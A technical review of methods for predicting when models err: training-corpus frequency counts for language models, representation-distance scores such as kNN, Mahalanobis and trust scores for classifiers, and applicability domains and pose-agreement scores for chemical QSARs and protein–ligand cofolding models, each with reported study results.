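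*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2's answers about frequent entities with its answers about entities whose names occur exactly once in the pretraining text. A language model wrote the multiple-choice questions from OLMo 2's training text, and guessing would give 25% correct. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 87% of the questions about frequent entities correctly and 54% of those about entities named once. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 92% and 68% correctly. The results for entities named once are better than one might expect from the GPT-2 experiment, in which the effect of one early passage faded. But some of these questions may be answerable by elimination, and an exact search for a name can miss other passages about the same entity.

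### What counts add to the model's own confidence

Most of these counts require the correct answer, which a success predictor does not have. The predictor can instead count how often the words and entities in the question appear in the training text and, once the model has responded, do the same for those in the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama. On open questions, counts for the question's wording had an AUROC of about 0.6, a little better than chance. The average log-probability the model gave to its own answer's tokens was a better predictor on every question set. On CoQA, where the model copies its answer from a supplied passage, the question's counts had no measurable relationship with success. The answer's counts did, but the relationship weakened when a looser scoring rule replaced exact matching. Short, common phrases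 may be more likely to match the answer key exactly.

Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the average accuracy of a small decision tree over five random splits, with the standard deviation.

| Questions | Answer's log-probability only | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
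| TriviaQA | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| CoQA | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are under two percentage points and may not come entirely from the counts, because the fuller classifier also received the question's log-probability. The gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks, because a simple threshold on the answer's log-probability reached 64.2% there, better than the tree that used the same information. One branch of the fuller tree caught 57 wrong outputs, but some of these only repeated the letter that marks a question in the prompt, and a simple format check would catch those without searching a trillion tokens.

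Counting how often two entities occur together may be more useful than counting words. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences that Llama 3.1 8B had written in response to factual questions. A small model extracted a subject and an object from each sentence, and the researchers counted how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. One false sentence gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, a town in New York, as 11777 instead of 11779. GPT-4o-mini judged it true, but the town and the wrong code never appear near each other in Wikipedia. The researchers did not test how much the counts add to predictions based on the model's own token probabilities. Flagging every sentence with a count of zero would also flag some true ones.

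*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the pretraining text to determine when a model should look something up. If the entities in a question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average in that text, the system retrieves Wikipedia passages before the model answers. It then checks each sentence the model writes. If a sentence links two entities that never occur within about 1,000 tokens of each other in the pretraining text, the system retrieves passages about the claim and has the model rewrite the sentence.

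On 1,000 questions that require combining facts from several articles, OLMo 2 13B answered 28.5% correctly without retrieval. The best method that relied on the model's internal signals, such as token probabilities, raised this to 29.7%, and the count-based system raised it to 41.7%. Retrieving after every sentence gave only 28.8%, so more frequent retrieval does not explain the improvement. But the systems also differ in what they search for and how they use the results, so the 12-point lead does not measure how much better counts are at predicting errors.

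### Where counts mislead

Counting answers is a poor predictor when the model has to calculate the answer. A model can solve a new arithmetic problem even if the training text never pairs that problem with its answer. Ye and colleagues compared school mathematics problems that were in OLMo 2's training data with problems that were not. The 7-billion-parameter version trained with reinforcement learning solved 74% of unseen problems from the GSM8K test set on the first try. It solved 80% of the GSM8K problems it had trained on, but only 67% of the problems from MetaMath, another set in its training data. The difficulty of the problems made more difference than whether the model had trained on them. The helpful text may be worked examples of the method, which researchers try to find with influence studies and which a search for the answer misses.

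Counts also ignore what the documents assert. A film and a director may often appear together because the director reviewed the film, and more documents may repeat a popular myth than correct it. When documents contradict each other, a count cannot show which answer the model will give. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on text in which every problem appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a random error. A model that followed only frequency would prefer the correct answer half the time. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better, but one with 86 million preferred the correct answer 59% of the time. The paper's explanation is that random errors are harder to compress than answers that follow a rule. If so, models would not show this preference when the false answers are also consistent.

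Later training changes a model's behaviour but not the pretraining counts. Ye and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo 2 7B that had learned from worked examples but not from reinforcement learning. It solved 18% of the unseen GSM8K problems on the first try, while the version with reinforcement learning, which had the same pretraining text, solved 74%.

Fan and colleagues used co-occurrence counts as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which raised the average accuracy of OLMo 2 13B on five sets of factual questions by 11 percentage points. Across six models, the average gain on PopQA was 12 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 5 to 8 points for the other quarters. A predictor fitted to the original models would therefore underestimate the retrained models' accuracy, most of all on popular subjects, though it might still rank the questions as well as before.

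### Who can compute the counts

Developers can search their own training data, but leading developers do not publish theirs, so outsiders can compute exact counts only for open models such as nanochat, Pythia and OLMo. Counting is manageable for these models. The FineWeb-Edu index takes up 326 gigabytes, and Infini-gram needs mainly disk space and ordinary processors. The counts can also cover more than one stage of training. For example, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses document counts from all three of OLMo 3's published training mixes.

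For closed models, researchers count in a public corpus instead, assuming that large collections of web text overlap. Min and colleagues used the OLMo 2 corpus to decide when GPT-5-chat should look facts up, and accuracy on one set of questions rose by 8.7 percentage points. Even a small corpus can give some indication of difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.45 between how often an answer appeared in one million sentences of Dutch news and average model accuracy on word puzzles.

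A substitute corpus is least reliable for specialised or recent material. A zero count for such material may only mean that the closed model's developer licensed texts that the public corpus lacks, or collected its web pages later.

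## Distance from the training data in a model's representation

A program can count names and phrases in a text corpus, but it has nothing comparable to count in a tissue patch or a photograph. Distance-based success predictors compare inputs by their representations instead, in three steps:

1. Run the training examples through the model and store their representations, usually the numbers just before the last layer.
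2. Run the new input through the model and take its representation from the same layer.
3. Compare the new representation with the stored ones and return a score.

A large distance suggests that the model's output has little support in the training data. Chemists use the same idea when they define an applicability domain for a model of molecules.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea of predicting from similar examples to an 11th-century book on optics. Methods that copy the answers of nearby examples provably work when the quantity to predict changes smoothly between similar inputs, or, for classification, when few inputs fall near the boundary between classes. Both conditions are hard to check on real data, and a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible. A neural network does not copy its neighbours'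 answers, so these proofs give a reason to expect that distance predicts its errors, but they do not guarantee it.

### Three distance scores

The simplest score is the average distance to the k nearest training examples:

kNN distance = (1/k) [ ‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖ + … + ‖h(x) − h(x_k)‖ ]

Here h(x) is the representation of the new input, x₁ to x_k are its nearest neighbours in the training data, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses k = 5. Other versions use only the distance to the k-th neighbour.

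Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, although training representations may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

Mahalanobis distance = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the representations spread around their class averages. Suppose the spread (standard deviation) is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. An input 4 units from the average scores 1 if it lies in the wide direction and 16 if it lies in the narrow one.

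Neither formula takes account of which class the model predicted. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that does:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

The method first discards a fixed fraction of the training examples in each class, those most isolated from the rest of the class, because they may be unusual or mislabelled. The distance to a class is then the distance to its nearest remaining example.

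Suppose the network represented each tissue patch with only two numbers. The healthy training patches are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 4), and the cancerous ones are at (7, 4), (8, 4), (7, 5) and (8, 5). The network labels a new patch at (4, 4) healthy. Its nearest cancerous neighbour is 3 units away and its nearest healthy neighbour, at (5, 4), is 1 unit away, so the trust score is 3. But the patch at (5, 4) is far from every other healthy patch and may be mislabelled. Once the method discards it, the nearest healthy patches are 5 units away and the trust score falls to 3/5, or 0.6. A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. If the network had labelled the new patch cancerous, the score would have been 5/3, or about 1.7.

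Because the trust score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data overall. A patch 30 units from the cancerous examples and 50 from the healthy ones would also score 0.6.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough data and reasonably separate classes, a high trust score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Even the best possible classifier would get some blurred patches wrong, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trust score predicts errors. In experiments on five small datasets with few features, the trust score identified errors better than the model's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the model became more accurate. On images the trust score offered little or no improvement, and Jiang, Kim and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

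### Training density and a bound on error

A network should make fewer mistakes on inputs that resemble many training examples. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, turned this intuition into a bound for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. The inputs that produce the same on/off pattern make up a linear activation region, within which the network is a single linear function.

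If a region contained 100 training examples, a standard inequality would limit the region's true error rate, with 95% confidence, to 14 percentage points above the rate observed on those examples. But in a deep network, nearly every new input falls in a region with no training examples, where the inequality gives no limit.

Ji and colleagues therefore let regions share evidence. They measure how far apart two regions are by counting the ReLUs that differ. The patterns 1011 and 1001, for instance, differ in one. Each training example then counts towards every region, with a weight that shrinks as this difference grows. The weights give region i a smoothed error rate R_i and a density P_i, which is high when many training examples have similar patterns. With N training examples in total, the following holds with probability above 1 − δ:

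expected smoothed error ≤ R_i + (1/P_i) √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Halving the density doubles the second term, so the bound is high for inputs in sparse parts of the representation.

The bound is useful for ranking inputs but not for estimating the error rate. It limits the smoothed error, which includes mistakes from other regions, and its values can be so large that Ji and colleagues used their logarithm. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the last layer of ReLUs. They chose the rate at which the weights shrink that best separated right from wrong answers on held-out images.

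Discarding the images with the highest bounds raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, averaged over thresholds. Two networks that classified 70% to 73% of all CIFAR-100 test images correctly were right on 90% to 92% of the remaining images. The average includes strict thresholds that discard most images, so an operator who needs predictions for most images would gain less.

Most of this gain is possible without training density, because entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, predicted errors about as well. On CIFAR-10, the bound had AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.889 on two networks, and entropy had 0.914 and 0.890. Density helped more in recognising images from a different collection, photographs of house numbers, where it reached 0.886 and 0.915, compared with 0.869 and 0.858 for entropy.

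A related predictor does not need the training data at all. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's class probabilities change when the input changes slightly. They took the derivative of every class probability p_i with respect to every pixel x_j:

local sensitivity = √( sum over i and j of (∂p_i/∂x_j)² )

Networks were much less sensitive to small input changes near training images than away from them. The test images with the highest sensitivity were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had sensitivities many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones. When a predicted probability is very close to 0 or 1, a small change in the input barely moves it, so a confident network can look stable even when it is wrong.

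### Feature collapse

A network learns features that help with its training task and may not learn others. It can therefore give a new kind of input almost the same representation as a familiar one, which is known as feature collapse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their representations overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, although the network would mislabel every dog because it had no label for them.

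A better distance formula can only partly solve this. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet by training a linear classifier to separate their representations of familiar and unfamiliar images. The classifier learned from examples of both, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. It still could not cleanly separate the harder collections of unfamiliar images from the familiar images, which suggests that much of the necessary information was missing from the representations.

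Irrelevant features caused further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best distinguished one unfamiliar collection, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made the distance worse at detecting others. A developer would have to know in advance which unfamiliar inputs to expect in order to choose the right directions. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

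### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often judge distance scores by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, assuming that a model fails on those and succeeds on the rest. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating a perfect detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They paired three familiar image collections with 27 unfamiliar ones and used two network designs, for 54 scenarios in total.

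In 18 of the scenarios, the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had no label for. In the median of these 18, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, or when an attacker had altered them to make the network misclassify them.

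The share of errors that a novelty detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, so it would make about 630 errors on 10,000 such images. Suppose it also receives 10,000 images of unknown classes, all of which it must misclassify. A perfect novelty detector would catch those 10,000 errors out of 10,630, or 94%. If only 100 images were of unknown classes, it would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. In a deployment where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors may come from inputs that look ordinary.

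Novelty detectors also flag inputs that the model handles correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images, that network still classified 80.4% of them correctly. A detector that flagged every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of safety methods, illustrates different causes of failure with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the developers designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn another sign because of how the developers trained it. Distance could reveal the Chinese sign and the rare one, but the sign the network failed to learn may be close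 to plenty of training images. Distance also does not show whether the nearby examples are enough to determine the correct answer, so the training data can support a prediction better for one input than for another at the same distance.

The best score for detecting novelty is often not the best for predicting errors. *MahaVar* (2026) reports average AUROCs for novelty detection on five collections of unfamiliar images of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.838 for kNN distance, and 0.810 for the network's confidence (its highest class probability). Confidence usually scores highest in tests of error prediction. Guérin and colleagues also found that the relative performance of six detectors differed between the two tasks. They suggest fitting detectors only to training examples that the network classifies correctly. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to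 77% without a meaningful increase in false alarms.

### Recent tests on predicting errors

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 scores on ImageNet networks, using 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
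| Network's confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| kNN distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY (distance and confidence) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Confidence beat all three pure distance scores on every network. Mahalanobis distance was fairly good on ConvNeXt-B but worse than chance on ViT-B/16, so a developer cannot assume that a distance score that works on one model will work on its replacement.

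Distance adds little to confidence, partly because confidence contains much of the same information. Training separates the classes in the representation, and both scores reflect how clearly an input belongs to one of them. Shin and Kim found that comparing an input with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, raised the AUROC of distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with confidence, the gain was only about 0.2 points.

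The paper's own method, CANARY, is designed to capture information that confidence lacks. It removes the 512 directions in which the training representations vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the input's distance to the 100th-nearest training image among those the network correctly assigned to the class it predicts for the input. CANARY then converts distance and confidence to percentiles and combines them, using the weight that gives the best ranking on ordinary validation images.

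CANARY matched or beat confidence by AUROC in 379 of 385 comparisons across five networks, and never trailed it by more than 0.0002. The average gains in the table are below 0.01, and the largest is on the network whose confidence was the weakest predictor. Shin and Kim note that the method can't catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. The birds in flight that networks mistook for aeroplanes may be examples.

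Combining scores can also make error prediction worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary images. Distance to the average of the predicted class predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence. Confidence and entropy together reached 0.924, but adding distance lowered this to 0.881, possibly because Gogulapati fitted the combination to estimate the probability of an error, whereas Shin and Kim tuned theirs to rank inputs. The result comes from a single training run with a very simple distance, so it is weak evidence against distance scores in general, but it agrees with earlier comparisons. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews that work and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat simple confidence at detecting errors.

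### Language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed classes, so researchers usually measure the Mahalanobis distance to a single average over a set of training texts. They also have to choose which layer's representations to use. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work on models with a separate encoder, such as translation models, used the last layers, while later studies suggest that middle layers may suit today's chatbot-style models better.

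*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages the activations over the words of the model's answer, so the score is available only after the model has answered. The score measures distance from the training examples for each task, not from the pretraining corpus. An input can be far from those examples even if the model learned what it needed in pretraining, so a large distance is weaker evidence that the model's training didn't cover the input than it would be for a tissue classifier.

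Some texts are also far from the task examples simply because they are unusual in general. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a broad background collection:

relative distance = distance to the task examples − distance to the background texts

Suppose two questions are both 50 units from the task examples, but the first is 45 units from the background texts and the second is 20. Subtracting the background distance from the task distance gives relative distances of 5 and 30, so only the second question appears to come from outside the task.

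This correction made a large difference in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark of models that find where to click on a screen. For five combinations of model and test set, plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.51, no better than chance, while the relative version had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.86. In one combination, the correction alone raised the AUROC from 0.386 to 0.859.

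Distance can be a useful predictor for some language-model tasks, but a developer needs examples with known outcomes to find out which version works. Some methods merge the distance ranking with a ranking based on the model's token probabilities, for example by averaging the two, because distance is meant to detect missing knowledge and the probabilities to detect noise. All these scores require the model's activations, which providers of closed models generally do not give to users.

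## Molecules and proteins: how well similarity to training data predicts accuracy

Chemical regulators may accept or reject a model's prediction for a substance based on how similar the substance is to the model's training data. These models, called QSARs (quantitative structure-activity relationships), predict a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its chemical structure. A QSAR's applicability domain is the region of inputs in which its predictions are considered reliable.

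### The applicability domain

Annex XI of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2020), allows companies to use a QSAR result instead of a laboratory test on four conditions. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method.

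A defined applicability domain is also one of the five principles for validating QSARs that the OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, agreed in 2004. The other four are a defined endpoint (the property the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of fit and predictive accuracy, and, if possible, an explanation in terms of chemical or biological mechanism.

Regulators then found that even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions for some substances. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. The framework defines the domain as the range of chemical structures and responses (values of the property) in which the model predicts "with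 a given reliability". A model usually performs better within a narrower domain, which is the trade-off between coverage and selective risk.

The framework leaves the choice of method to developers, and many methods exist. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a software library that includes 11. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto, 2018) reports that most proposed methods measure a molecule's distance from the training set and count the molecule as inside the domain if that distance is below a threshold.

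Chemists often base this distance on Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Suppose a developer requires a similarity of at least 0.4 to the closest training molecule. If a new molecule has 40 features, its closest training molecule has 50, and they share 30, then they have 60 different features between them. Their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5, so the new molecule is inside the domain. If they shared only 18 features, the similarity would be 18/72, or 0.25, and the new molecule would be outside.

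A simpler rule checks whether each numerical property of the molecule lies within the range found in the training set. Cassano, Manganaro and colleagues (2010), in *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity*, applied this rule to a model that predicts whether a substance interferes with an organism's development. The model was right on 49 of 58 test compounds. The rule flagged one of the nine errors and one correct prediction.

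Similarity was a better predictor of correctness. The average similarity to a compound's three closest matches in the dataset was 0.829 for correct predictions and 0.717 for wrong ones. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads would imply an AUROC of about 0.86, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine wrong predictions.

### When a molecule falls outside

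If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the OECD framework advises against considering the prediction further without a valid justification, such as a laboratory test being technically impossible when regulators still need a number. Otherwise, the company can test the substance or look for a model whose domain covers it.

In *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation*, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which evaluates companies' submissions under REACH, explains how it handles borderline cases. A substance slightly outside one range can still pass if the training set contains good analogues, meaning relevantly similar substances, and the model predicts them well. ECHA's experts judge whether the analogues make sense for the property being predicted, and they do not use the Tanimoto number.

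One of the agency's examples uses a regulatory threshold of 2,000 litres per kilogram for the bioconcentration factor, which measures how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. The prediction for a new substance is more credible if all its analogues are below the threshold and the model predicted them accurately. If the analogues lie close to the threshold on both sides, an error of the same size could change the regulatory outcome.

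For each new compound, the CAESAR software shows the six most similar training compounds with their measured and predicted toxicity. Cassano and colleagues advise against using the model if it underestimates the toxicity of these six. But their model classified all its training compounds correctly, so success on six of them is weak evidence that it will classify a new one correctly. Similar compounds that the developers kept out of training would make a better test.

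Some QSARs search a molecule for fragments associated with toxicity. If the search finds none, the molecule may be safe, or it may contain a harmful fragment that was missing from the training data. ECHA therefore does not accept a search that finds none as sufficient evidence of safety.

A model can be wrong about a molecule that closely resembles its training data, because a small structural change sometimes alters a molecule's activity completely. Chemists call this an activity cliff. In one dataset that Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto studied, a molecule's 23 nearest neighbours all belonged to the opposite class, and both learning algorithms they tested always misclassified it. They identified the cliff by comparing the molecule's class with those of its neighbours, which is impossible for a new molecule whose class is unknown.

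### Predicting how a ligand binds to a protein

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into the protein it binds to. Cofolding models predict the structure of the two together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. The ligand's predicted position and shape are called its pose. These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, so outsiders can compare new cases with the likely training data.

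Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, did this for AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. A successful prediction had to place the ligand's atoms within an average of 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions and closely reproduce the distances between ligand and protein.

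They measured each system's similarity to a training system as

similarity = 100 × (overlap of the two ligand poses) × (share of the binding pocket that matches)

The overlap accounts for the ligands' volume and the placement of their chemical features. If two poses overlap by 0.9 but only half of the pocket matches, the similarity is 45. Each new system's score is its similarity to the closest training system.

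When the researchers sorted the systems into bands by similarity to the training data, all four models succeeded less often in the less similar bands. The trend remained when they kept only one system from each group of related systems, so a few heavily studied proteins do not explain it. Three-quarters of the ligands had a similarity above 50, so an average success rate on newly released structures mostly describes cases similar to the training data.

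Conventional docking programs use physics-based scoring to fit a ligand into a given protein structure. When Škrinjar and colleagues supplied the true protein structure and the location of its pocket, docking worked about equally well at all levels of similarity, which suggests that dissimilar systems are not inherently harder. They also tested copying the ligand's position from the closest training structure and making small adjustments. On highly similar systems, this came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy when both methods were scored on the best of 25 attempts.

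The main exception was ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training structures, which accounted for most of the successes on dissimilar systems. Many were cofactors (helper molecules that enzymes need) or resembled the building blocks of proteins and DNA. Training on a ligand in many different pockets may help a model place it in a new one, but most drug-like molecules appear in only a few known structures.

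More training data helped mainly by making more test cases similar to the training set. Boltz-2 trained on structures released up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 archive entries to the training data. As a result, more of the new systems fell into the high-similarity bands, but Boltz-2 did not discernibly improve on Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity.

High similarity did not guarantee a correct prediction either. In one case, all four models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, producing the mirror image of what the input specified, possibly because they copied a similar group in the closest training structure. Physical plausibility was also a poor indicator of whether a system resembled the training data. Among successful predictions, 67% passed a set of physical checks when similarity was below 50, and 72% passed when it was above 50.

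The Runs N' Poses measure explains errors afterwards but cannot forecast them, because computing it requires the ligand's experimental pose, which is what the model is meant to predict. If the predicted pose were used instead, a system could look familiar only because the model had wrongly copied a training pose.

### Similarity, confidence and agreement

Forecasters therefore need scores they can compute before the experiment. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) compares several such scores on the same benchmark, using seven cofolding models. For each system, each model had generated 25 structures from the same input. Only the random sampling varies among those 25 structures, so this differs from comparing separately trained models that fit the data equally well.

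Their CORE score measures how closely the 25 poses agree. For each pose, it takes the distances to the three most similar other poses and caps each distance at 2 ångströms:

CORE = 1 − average of [ min(distance, 2 Å) / 2 Å ]

Suppose 20 of 25 poses each have neighbours at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 ångströms, and the other five have no neighbour within 2 ångströms. For each of the 20, dividing the distances by 2 gives penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The other five each get a penalty of 1. The average penalty over all 25 poses is 0.36, so the CORE score is 0.64.

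Broster and colleagues discarded physically invalid poses and then checked whether the pose with the highest ipTM was correct. The ipTM score is the model's estimate of how accurately it has positioned the ligand and protein relative to each other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven models.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Available before the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.866 | yes |
| Distance between the two closest poses | 0.850 | yes |
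| Runs N' Poses similarity | 0.771 | no |
| ipTM | 0.757 | yes |
| Model's overall confidence | 0.714 | yes |
| Ligand similarity (Tanimoto) | 0.689 | yes |
| Protein sequence identity | 0.580 | yes |

Agreement between poses predicted accuracy better than even the similarity measure that requires knowing the correct answer. Most of the advantage came from using agreement rather than from the particular formula for measuring it, since the distance between the two closest poses did nearly as well. Averaging CORE with ipTM lowered the AUROC to 0.851.

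With no predictions flagged, selective risk was 38.7%. Flagging the half with the lowest CORE scores reduced it to 12.7%, while flagging the half with the lowest ipTM reduced it to 20.8%. The difference was larger in the lowest-scoring tenth, where 5.8% of predictions were correct when ranked by CORE, compared with 27.3% when ranked by ipTM.

The extra samples were much less useful for finding a better pose. In about three-quarters of cases, all 25 poses were correct or all 25 were wrong, so choosing among them could not change the result. Before invalid poses were removed, choosing the pose with the highest ipTM succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random.

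A confidence threshold also does not transfer from one model to another. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the ipTM value that best separated right from wrong poses was 0.99 for Protenix but 0.75 for Chai-1.

Similarity and agreement sometimes predicted opposite outcomes. Where CORE was in its top quarter and Runs N' Poses similarity was in its bottom quarter, 169 of 205 predictions were correct, compared with only 65 of 212 where the reverse was true. On one system with a similarity of just 4.6, every model produced 25 correct poses.

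A model's predictions can still agree on a wrong pose. For a system with a similarity of 90.2, Chai-1 produced a tight cluster of poses with a CORE score of 0.885, but none were correct. They were close, with a typical error of 2.23 ångströms. Agreement could also become less informative if developers build models to sample the different poses a ligand takes in reality, because a spread of poses would then no longer imply that the model was uncertain.

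### Familiar proteins and unfamiliar ligands

Most proteins in Runs N' Poses had close relatives in the training data. Even in the 30 to 40 similarity band, the closest training protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the new one. If nearly all the proteins are familiar, protein similarity cannot explain much of the variation in success, so the low AUROC for sequence identity does not mean that a familiar protein makes no difference.

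Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested models on a single target, Mac1, which is part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of their 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, 489 were good enough for evaluation. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%.

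Kim and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between AlphaFold3's errors and a ligand's similarity to its closest training ligand, whether they measured similarity by Tanimoto score or by largest shared substructure. They illustrate this with two ligands that had comparable similarity to the training data. All the methods correctly placed the small, rigid one but misplaced the other, which was larger and had a flexible link. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 were highly confident about the wrong pose.

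These ligands were more familiar to the models than their chemical similarity suggests. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs. The new ones bind at the same site, make many of the same contacts and mostly belong to four structural groups. Many of them would probably have scored as similar to training examples on the Runs N' Poses measure, which compares poses instead of chemical structures. The Mac1 results therefore show that a model can handle chemically different ligands on a protein that is well covered in its training data, but they provide little evidence about new proteins.

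The models' confidence was moderately useful for recognising correct poses on Mac1, with AUROCs of about 0.75. But a score that predicts whether a pose is correct may not predict whether the molecule binds at all. When Kim and colleagues used AlphaFold3's confidence to separate molecules that bind from those that do not on three other proteins, the AUROCs were only between 0.46 and 0.61.

*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) mainly examined how well models predict binding strength for proteins of widely varying familiarity. It measured familiarity by counting the structures from the same protein family in PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured binding strengths. The correlation between the model Nesso-1's predictions and the measured strengths was 0.105 for proteins with no relatives in the collection and 0.551 for families with more than 300 structures.

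A simpler model that had never trained on the family under test showed no such rise. Its correlation was 0.259 for proteins without relatives and 0.177 for the largest families. This makes it less likely that the well-studied families are just easier to predict. Nesso-1's developers have not disclosed its training data, so a family's size in a public collection is only a proxy for what the model trained on. The result for the largest families comes from only seven families, though removing any one barely changed it.

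Within each level of family support, however, Nesso-1 was no more accurate on ligands that resembled others in the collection than on unfamiliar ones. In the least-supported families, it was more accurate on the unfamiliar ligands, perhaps because the similar ones came from series of near-identical molecules that are hard to rank.

A correlation across many predictions can exaggerate how well family support predicts the error of a single one. After adjusting for ligand similarity, protein length and other factors, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in support reduced Nesso-1's typical error by 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.35 in binding strength. This difference is real but modest for someone deciding whether to flag one prediction.

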